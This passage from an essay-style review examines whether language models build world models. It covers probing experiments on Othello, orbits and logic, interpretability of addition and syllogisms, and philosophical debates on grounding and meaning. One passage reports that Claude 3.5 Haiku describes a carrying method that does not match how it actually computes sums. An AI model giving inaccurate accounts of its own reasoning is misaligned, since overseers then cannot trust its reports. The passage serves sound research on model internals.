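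Expert players and efficient drivers leave most possible positions and routes unexplored, so a model trained on their choices can predict well without learning what happens elsewhere. Random moves and random walks, by contrast, reach many positions that a sensible person would avoid. Much of the incoherence in these experiments may therefore come from the training data rather than the training method. Text written by people probably has the same gap, since people rarely write down what follows from situations that never come up.

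Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. Suppose one prompt says that A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2, and another says that A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3. Both leave the same single arrangement possible, so a model should accept exactly the same further statements after either prompt. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements settled the arrangement, but it scored only 21% for treating equivalent sets of statements alike. The highest score was 53%, from a version of Qwen 1.5. These models are old now, and the test only covered a toy puzzle, but the result shows that a general-purpose model can solve a problem perfectly and still judge closely related questions inconsistently.

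### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train a model a little further on a new task and look at how it generalises. They call this test an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read the model's activations as the name might suggest. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when it must generalise from few examples. Someone who knows physics can often learn about a new quantity from a few measurements, because she already knows which facts about a system could matter. Similarly, a model that has learned the state of some world, such as the position of the discs on a board, should tend to settle on rules that depend on that state.

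Their simplest world is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads, with a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. If there are three pads and the frog starts on pad 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to pad 2, while "right, right, stay" takes it to pad 3.

In each round of the test, the researchers randomly label every pad 0 or 1, train a fresh copy of the model on the labels for some sequences of calls, and then have it label others. Suppose that over four rounds, the labels for pads 2 and 3 are 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 0, then 1 and 1. A model that keeps track of the frog will give "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" the same label in all four rounds, which is called respecting state. It will give "right, right, left" and "right, right,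 stay" different labels in the first two rounds, when the labels of their pads differ, which is called distinguishing state.

A model that only counts how many times the frog has called "right" will label "right, right, left" and "right, right, stay" alike in every round, because both contain two, and so fail to distinguish pad 2 from pad 3. It may also give "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" different labels, even though both end on pad 2.

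Vafa and colleagues scored models from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect). The models did well with two or three pads and worse as the number of pads grew. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the models' top predictions for the frog's next move were legal, but "stay" is always legal, so a model could get this result by always predicting "stay", without tracking the frog.

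A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An identical network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model's low score for distinguishing boards is partly understandable, because a model with a good picture of the board might reasonably treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar. That doesn't explain why it gave different answers about the same board, or why training on the game didn't improve either score.

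Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a model to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The model seems to have recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

However, training on the game did help with more natural questions. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to say which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer that had learned to play was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not. On whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. So the transformer had learned a good deal about the board that it could use for new purposes, but it did not have a strong tendency to treat the board as the only thing that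 matters.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

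In Newton's theory, a planet's future motion depends on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planet and its sun. Vafa and colleagues used the inductive bias probe to show that the transformer did not generalise from these quantities. When they trained it on new tasks, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and answers that differed for orbits in nearly the same state.

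They then trained it to predict the force F on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the transformer's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, including

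F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that bases each prediction on the most similar known cases, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues describe the transformer as behaving as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. I am wary of picturing it as switching between five laws, because the samples were drawn at random from one set of test predictions. If those predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return whatever happens to fit each sample best. A more cautious conclusion is that the transformer had not learned any law of force.

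A planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit, so nobody could work out the force on it from its motion alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions depend on both masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is no better.

They ran only a small test on general-purpose language models. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. Across five solar systems, most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and these models can state Newton's law when asked. The test therefore measured whether they would recognise an unlabelled quantity in a handful of cases. It is much weaker evidence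 than the transformer experiment, and it concerns a different kind of system.

### From Kepler to Newton

Vafa told MIT that his team was asking whether AI systems had so far moved from good predictions to world models, not whether they could. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues took up the question of whether they could in *From Kepler to Newton* (ICML 2026). They think the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem, and they made three changes.

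Liu and colleagues first changed how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and made every interval a separate token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals have nothing in common, so the network has to learn from the data which intervals are next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the original transformer had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances, so Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

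That created another problem. When the network predicted a long orbit, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. So they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors in its own earlier predictions.

Finally, they limited how far back the network could look. For small time steps Δt, Newton's laws imply that

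next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term adds the pull of the sun. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one if the network can calculate the acceleration. Given a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler would have done.

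Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more positions also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the system that contained the deeper principle scored lower.

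This is a good answer to anyone who concluded from the earlier experiment that transformers can't learn physics from trajectories, but it doesn't show that the original transformer understood more than Vafa and colleagues thought. Liu and colleagues agree that it had no Newtonian model, which they explain partly by its lack of a good map of space. The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* overstates the result by calling the law impossible to learn without these changes, since the experiments show only that the law did not appear without them.

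The new result also has limits. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, and did not alter the network's representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed. The equation above gives some reason to think that the network uses the force, because it could hardly predict so well from only two positions otherwise. But they also simplified the world so that every orbit had one planet and the sun always had the same mass. A network trained on such data does not need to represent the sun's mass, so, unlike Newton's formula, it could not give the length of the year if the sun were twice as heavy. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation. They don't report repeating the inductive bias probe, which would be the most direct test.

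### Two routes to a sum

Researchers who look inside models often find several narrow procedures running side by side instead of one general one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them ends in 5, and the model answers 95.

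This method is sound whenever the estimate is good enough, though it isn't how children learn to add at school. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, describes an addition mechanism with even more parallel parts. To add 6 and 8, the mechanism separately finds the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, then combines them. Together, these simple parts represent a number quite precisely, so finding many mechanisms in a model does not show that it represents numbers incorrectly.

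When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing it. Its explanation is therefore a bad guide to how it computes the answer. The researchers' diagrams are also incomplete, because their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for a short prompt.

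### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT seems to work out the board from a large collection of narrow rules. In 2024, researchers traced one of these rules to a single neuron. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule works only at that place on the board. The network apparently has to learn separate versions for different squares, whereas a person would use the same rule everywhere for trapping discs in a row.

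Such rules are sometimes wrong. The neuron for A4 can become active when B4 or C4 should count as "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. The researchers found hundreds of other neurons that detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is a useful shortcut because edge and corner squares become more likely to be legal as the game goes on. Shortcuts like this might explain why, late in the game, Othello-GPT often finds the legal moves before probes can read the whole board correctly. Beckmann and Queloz accept that its representation of the board is unevenly accurate.

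The network's design partly explains the clutter. A person can update the board after each of sixty moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers for the next. It has to work out the whole position afresh each time, much of it in parallel. The researchers' best guess was that it uses a "bag" of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a more compact procedure.

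In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed that this sort of disorder is common, an idea they called the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity separately in several places, as with the rule for A4. It is entangled if changing one thing also disturbs others that should be independent of it. Kumar's team compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others drew the same pictures but were produced by ordinary training. The bred networks were much tidier inside. Changing one connection in a bred network might open and close the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes to the trained networks tended to distort the picture.

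Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have the same flaw, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things. This is still a conjecture for large language models. Orderly internal structure doesn't help a network that only ever draws one picture, but a language model must handle endless variations, which should favour reusable mechanisms. Still, the comparison shows that networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how orderly they are inside.

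### A syllogism circuit

Logic provides the clearest example of a tidy mechanism that is not quite what it seems. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the model as correct if it gave the right answer, C, a higher probability than B.

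Kim and colleagues found a circuit that works by correcting an error. Early on, part of the network favours B simply because "all A are B" appears earlier in the text. Another part detects that B has occurred twice, and a component in the middle of the network then suppresses it. Later components copy C to the end of the sentence. Performance fell when they disabled the circuit, and fully recovered when they kept it and disabled the other components of the same type.

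The circuit carried over to real words as long as the premises were true, as in an argument that all men are mortal. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", disabling the circuit still hurt performance, but the circuit alone could no longer restore it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's beliefs about the world partly contaminate its reasoning. But this result shows only that the model needs other components in these cases, not that those components interfere. Changing the subject of the argument, such as "men", gives better evidence, because the subject should not affect whether the model ranks C above B. The change had almost no effect with letters but a noticeable effect, on average, with words.

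"Contaminate" is a better word than "override", because some models still reason well when the premises are false. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the newer small models Kim and colleagues tested, was right 100% of the time with letters, 99% with true premises and 90% with false ones. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models tend to accept a syllogism if they find its conclusion believable and reject it if they don't. If most people have some grasp of logic, then being swayed by content can't by itself show that a system has none.

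A more serious doubt is whether the circuit tracks validity at all. The premises in "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" don't imply that all A are C. Cats and dogs are all animals, for example, but no cat is a dog. Yet B again occurs twice, so a mechanism that suppresses the repeated term might well answer C. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their experiments don't show whether the circuit makes this mistake. Across those forms, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%, which one would not expect from a model with a general grasp of syllogisms.

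### Partial world model or collection of heuristics?

These results could mean that LLMs have partial world models, which are reliable in some places and wrong or missing in others. Or they could mean that LLMs have only heuristics, which produce the right answers so often that researchers mistake them for a world model.

The local rules in Othello-GPT do not settle which of these interpretations is right, because a set of heuristics can build a world model. Even if the network works out the position in a messy way, it combines the results into one reasonably accurate representation of the board, and the editing experiments showed that its moves depend on that representation.

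Changing one fact inside a model and measuring how far the effects spread would help distinguish the two interpretations. If the model has a picture of some part of the world, the change should alter every answer that depends on that fact, including answers that training never rewarded. Any failures should cluster where the picture is incomplete or wrong. If the model has only heuristics, altering one should change the answers it covers but not closely related ones. For example, replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the capital it gave for the state containing Dallas. If the model was using a picture of where Dallas is, the same replacement should also change its answers about the state's governor, neighbours and nearest ocean.

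In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) ran a test of this general kind on small networks. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 places connected by actions, such as "left" and "right", that obey a simple rule. In one world, going left and then right always brings you back to where you started. They trained networks on 95% of the moves and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the rule and the training moves. For instance, a network that had seen that going left from place 1 leads to place 2 should infer that going right from place 2 leads back to place 1.

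Networks trained in the ordinary way, by seeing each place along a path and predicting the next, learned the moves in the training data but did no better than chance on those left out. In 64% of their errors, they answered as if two different actions led to the same place, although nearly all the training data contradicted this. This pattern looks much more like a bad heuristic than a partial map.

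But a small change in training raised accuracy on the missing moves to 96% on average for three kinds of rule. Detkov and Thomson hid the places in the middle of each path, so that a network had to work out where two moves in a row would lead. The networks still failed completely on a fourth kind of rule, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

They found something similar in language models with up to 4 billion weights, which they trained further on the family relations of renamed people. When trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models drew about 1% of the inferences tested. When trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they drew 73% of the inferences about grandparents. The models still could not reliably infer facts like "Ines's child is Dana" from facts like "Dana's parent is Ines". These results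 concern facts learned in training, and a model may do much better when the facts are in its prompt.

Detkov and Thomson also counted how many rounds of inference each missing move required. A network trained on hidden paths of two moves got 95% of the one-round moves right, but only 49% of the two-round moves. When the training paths had four hidden moves, accuracy on the two-round moves rose to 95%. A system can therefore make one-step inferences from what it has learned but often fail at two-step ones, which we wouldn't expect from either a complete world model or a set of unconnected heuristics.

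## What makes an internal state about the world, and can text alone supply it?

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each one. As the program runs, it produces jet streams, which are high-altitude bands of fast wind that circle the Earth. A meteorologist can easily locate them from the stored numbers. But no variable in the program stands for a jet stream, and no step of the calculation looks up where one is. The program only calculates how the air in each box affects the air in the boxes next to it.

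A probe trained on those numbers would locate the jet streams very accurately, but it would have found only a correlate, something in the program that varies with the jet streams. The wind variables represent the wind in each box because the program uses them that way. Similarly, a language model's activations could vary with cities or colours without representing them. Activations vary with many things, and researchers need some way to tell which of those things the model represents.

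### Criteria for a representation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the pattern must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. The last criterion separates a representation from a mere sign. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, whereas smoke without fire is not an error.

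Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the criterion of information precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here R is the internal state and z is the thing it may represent. H(R) is how unpredictable R is, in bits, and H(R | z) is how unpredictable it remains once we know z. For example, half of a set of prompts might be about French cities and half about Japanese ones, and the internal state might have two possible values. If the value always matches the country, the state carries 1 bit of information about the country. If it matches nine times in ten for both countries, it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If it matches only half the time, it carries none.

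The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion, on which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing were simply carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. Mutual information allows for mismatches, but it doesn't determine whether they are errors. The state that matches the country nine times in ten may represent the country and be wrong the rest of the time, or it may represent, without error, whether the city's name looks French.

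Yetman keeps the condition about information and divides use into three further conditions. The system must be able to exploit the information about z. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour concerning z, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in producing that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, but its owner does nothing that concerns the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Yetman holds that any state that meets all four conditions is a representation, but leaves open whether a state could be a representation without meeting them all.

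The four leave out the possibility of error, which Harding included because accurate representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who reverses north and south when reading an accurate map will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but they don't show that a representation could be immune to error. The second example even assumes that representations can be wrong, since a map can be wrong about the other streets only if it represents them. So Harding's criterion survives, but it needs an account of what sets the standard of correctness.

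Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers representations that work like maps, with internal relations that match relations in the world. Such matches can easily occur by chance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relations. The brain's processing, for example, is not sensitive to slight differences in colour between neurons, so those differences can't represent anything. The system's success at its task must also depend on how closely the internal relations match the ones in the world.

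### Othello-GPT and the capital of Poland

Othello-GPT, the small network that learned the game from lists of moves, meets these criteria about as well as any artificial system does. The probes showed that it carries information about the discs, and the edits to its internal board showed that it uses this information. Its behaviour is robust, since a copy of it played legally even after an opening left out of its training. Its representation can also be wrong, because the network's task is to predict legal moves, and a representation that doesn't match the board can lead to illegal ones.

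No experiment on Othello could show whether the network represents the board or only the list of moves, but the distinction matters little. The list completely determines the board, so every fact about the discs is also a complicated fact about the list.

In ordinary language, what people write can differ from the facts. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that learned from older text will still answer "Warsaw", which is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to predict what people write.

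The available experiments don't settle whether a model's internal states track relations in the world or only relations in text. In one experiment, described by Williams, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick isolated the change in a model's activations that took it from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same change to the activations for China and Somalia, the model tended towards "Beijing" and "Mogadishu". In 37% of cases the change had no effect. The result suggests that the model's processing is sensitive to an internal relation that matches the relation between a country and its capital. But the names of countries and their capitals are also related in text, because they occur in the same sentences, and the model may be using only that relation.

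Williams proposes a test using cases where the real capitals and the word statistics probably diverge. For example, people mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more. The closest existing experiment is in the 2023 paper *More than Correlation*, which moved two models' activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country. Moving the activations closer helped slightly. The experiment did not include the comparison with word statistics, so it does not answer Williams's question.

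### Meaningful features in untrained networks

Tools for finding features can report them even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and to copies of the same models with random weights. They scored each feature by having another language model describe it from some of the text that activated it, then try to predict from the description alone which tokens would activate it.

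Features from the random copies scored relatively badly in the smallest models, but about as well as features from the trained model in the largest. A network with random weights still gives similar activations to each occurrence of "Tuesday", because the token starts as the same vector each time. A feature for that token is therefore easy to find and describe. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token, the scores fell almost to chance.

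The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. In the random copies, features in every layer mostly responded to only one or a few tokens.

A "Tuesday" feature in a random network carries information about the text, but it fails the criterion of use. The network's predictions are useless with or without the feature, so it has no successful behaviour to explain. Turning up the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model describe itself as a bridge, whereas turning up a feature in a random network could only change one meaningless output into another.

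Interventions don't show everything, however. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model as it was and made the autoencoder partly random instead. They fixed the autoencoder's directions at random values in some versions, and in others they let training move the directions only slightly from a random start. On a standard test of whether features allow precise edits to the model, these versions scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of autoencoder found fewer than a tenth of the features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well.

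The edits still show that the language model held the relevant information and used it. They don't show that the tool divided up the information as the model does, because partly random directions worked just as well. Replacing Texas with California is better evidence than an average score, since it produced the one answer, Sacramento, that the researchers' interpretation predicted. Even there, it is safer to conclude that the model uses information about the state than that it has a distinct unit for Texas. Claims about Othello-GPT's board are safer still, because the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for and the same probes failed on an untrained network.

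### The Chinese Room

A critic can accept that language models contain representations in this technical sense and still deny that the models understand anything. The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument for this position in 1980. In his thought experiment, a man who reads only English is alone in a room with an enormous rulebook. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the characters by their shapes and pushes back the characters the rules tell him to. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man has no idea what any of it means. Because the man follows a program without understanding Chinese, Searle concluded that following a program can't by itself produce understanding.

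According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the entire system, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

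But something can be true of a system inside the man without being true of the man. If someone asked him in English where he grew up, he might answer "Denver", while the rules might lead him to write "Shanghai" when asked the same question in Chinese. There seem to be two sources of answers in one head, and he can report on only one of them. This shows that Searle can't infer that the other source lacks understanding just because the man does, though it doesn't prove that the other source understands anything.

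If the man in Searle's Chinese room carried out Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, without knowing what its 60 tokens stood for, he wouldn't realise he was playing a game. But the numbers on his paper would encode the positions of the discs, and a researcher who altered a few of those numbers could predict how his moves would change. His ignorance is therefore no evidence against internal representations. Searle's argument can succeed only by showing that such representations aren't enough for understanding.

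In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish Searle's argument from a narrower problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could have meanings that don't depend on people interpreting them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. He thought engineers could solve the problem by connecting symbols to the world through the senses. Language models work with vectors instead of arbitrary symbols, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem still arises, because being close to other vectors does not make a vector about anything outside the model.

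### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Their premise is that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

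To support this claim, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. When A writes about coconuts, the octopus sends back the kind of reply B would have sent. According to Bender and Koller, it has no idea that the word has anything to do with coconuts.

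A may be convinced that she is still talking to B. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People normally meet fluent language only when someone means something by it, so they sense a mind behind it even when they have too little evidence for one. But Freire and colleagues add that this doesn't make every such judgement mistaken.

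Bender and Koller also expected the octopus's replies to reveal that it didn't understand. If a bear attacked A and she asked how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus would have no useful advice. This prediction has failed for language models, since current models give sensible advice in unfamiliar emergencies. But their claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, because if form alone can't supply meaning, an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears might still know nothing about them.

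### What form contains

Bender and Koller's premise is less secure than it looks, because the form of a text depends on the world. People mention Lyon alongside Paris more often than alongside Osaka, partly because Lyon is closer to Paris. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many things, from social structure to geography. Form therefore carries a great deal of information about what people use it to talk about.

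Colour is a good test, because a model that has only read text has never seen any. Williams describes a 2021 study that compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard chart of how similar the colours look to people. The match was modest but better than chance. Yetman describes a 2022 study that gave a language model 60 colour codes (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue) with their names, all from one part of the spectrum. The researchers then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random.

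The researchers also shifted all the pairs together, so that every code had a wrong name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did equally well, at 36%. Yetman takes this as evidence that the model had learned the structure of the colours instead of memorising pairs. That seems right, but the result also supports Bender and Koller, because the structure the model relied on works as well with the wrong names as with the right ones, and so doesn't determine which colour is red.

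*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) raises a different doubt: text reflects people's simplified picture of the world, so a language model trained on text imitates that picture rather than the world. This is a good reason to expect models to repeat common mistakes, but it doesn't show that their internal states are about people's pictures rather than the world. A student who learns geography from an atlas depends on the mapmaker's picture, including its mistakes, but her beliefs are still about rivers and mountains.

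So text can supply a lot of structure that matches the world, but for an internal state to be about the world, something must also connect that structure to one part of the world rather than another. Philosophers have proposed three main ways this might happen without perception or physical action.

### Meaning from a word's role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of meaning doesn't require a connection to the world, because the meaning of a word or concept lies mainly in its relations to others. Many meaningful words, such as "unicorn", refer to nothing, and nobody can point to justice. The concept of debt, for example, is defined by its connections to borrowing, owing and repaying. If a language model's internal states relate to one another as these concepts do, then on this view they have at least part of the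 same meaning.

This is most convincing for words that we use mainly to make inferences. Someone who always reasons correctly with "not", "and" and "seven" seems to know what they mean, and it is hard to say what seeing something would add to that knowledge.

But the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject, as with the shifted colours and the symbols in the modular addition network. A defender can reply that real language is far harder to reinterpret. "Red" is related to "blood", "tomato" and "stop" as well as to other colour words, so anyone who reinterprets it has to reinterpret those words too. This makes rival interpretations more contrived but doesn't eliminate them, since someone could in principle reinterpret every word at once. Relations among words can carry a lot of information about what strawberries are like without making anything in the model about strawberries.

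### Reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look for the missing connection in the people who wrote the text. Most of us have never met Napoleon and know only a few facts about him, some of them probably wrong. We can still refer to him because we got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. As Chen and colleagues explain, defenders of this view extend the chain to language models. The models learned "Napoleon" and "strawberry" from people with suitable connections to Napoleon and strawberries, so their words can refer to the same things.

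On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus example proves less than they think. The octopus learned the word "coconut" from two people who used it to refer to coconuts, so its messages may also refer to coconuts, even if it wouldn't recognise one.

Critics reply that a speaker joins the chain only by intending to use the name as others do, and that language models have no such intentions. Other critics require some contact through the senses. Another problem is that much simpler programs would also inherit reference. An n-gram program that has counted words in the same books is also causally connected to Napoleon through their authors, and it also outputs his name. If that is enough for reference, then reference doesn't distinguish a language model from a table of word statistics. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument may well be right about words, but it doesn't explain how anything inside the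 model could be about Napoleon.

### Functions from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding", including connections to the senses, to other words and to other speakers. This section concerns the kind they call referential grounding, which makes an internal state about a particular thing. They argue that some language models have it because training can give their internal states the function of tracking the world.

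The idea comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts survived natural selection. Williams gives the example of a frog that snaps at small dark things flying past. Frogs kept this habit because such things were usually flies, which frogs eat. When a frog catches a pellet instead, it has made a mistake, even though the pellet was small, dark and flying.

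Training is also a kind of selection, since it preserves whatever improves the model's score. If training preserved an internal state because it tracked which country a city is in, tracking the country is the state's function, and the state misrepresents whenever it gets the country wrong. This supplies the standard of correctness that Harding's last criterion needs. Identifying the function would also settle whether the state that matched the country nine times in ten represents countries or French-looking names.

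A state's function depends on what training rewarded. Williams argues that the first stage, predicting text, rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. If most people wrongly wrote that Warsaw was still Poland's capital, this stage would penalize the model for correcting them. A later stage, in which people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, can reward an answer because it is true. Models trained this way are therefore better candidates for having states that are about the world. Williams doesn't rule out models trained only to predict text, because such a model might keep an accurate record of capitals and use it to predict what a badly informed writer would say.

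Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that the second stage matters so much, because it mainly controls what the model says and leaves its internal representations largely as they were, and because earlier models already handled meaning in similar ways without it. A defender can answer that a state may acquire a new function without changing, if later training keeps it for a new reason. But then, if the second stage left a model's weights exactly as they were, the model's states could become about Poland although nothing inside it had changed. Anyone who thinks that understanding depends only on what is inside a system will find that hard to accept.

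Raters score a false answer they believe as highly as a true one, so training on ratings seems to select answers that look true to people. A fly nourishes the frog whatever anyone thinks about it, but truth affects a model's ratings only through the raters' opinions, so it is less clear that the training selected for tracking the truth. The problem is smaller when the raters check the facts carefully, and it disappears when the reward depends directly on the facts.

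*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim it is. They say that grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. This modest conclusion matters to anyone who holds that understanding consists in having a world model, because without an account of referential grounding, a structure inside a language model could match the world perfectly and still not be a model of it.

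### Images, tools and feedback from action

Many models in use in 2026 accept photographs as well as text, search the web, and write and run programs. Researchers have also connected language models to robots. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system that could respond to news of a spilled drink by finding a sponge and wiping up the mess. Bender and Koller's premise concerns systems trained only on form, so it doesn't apply to a model that has learned from images or from the results of its own actions. If their octopus had a camera on A's beach, it could find out which objects A calls coconuts.

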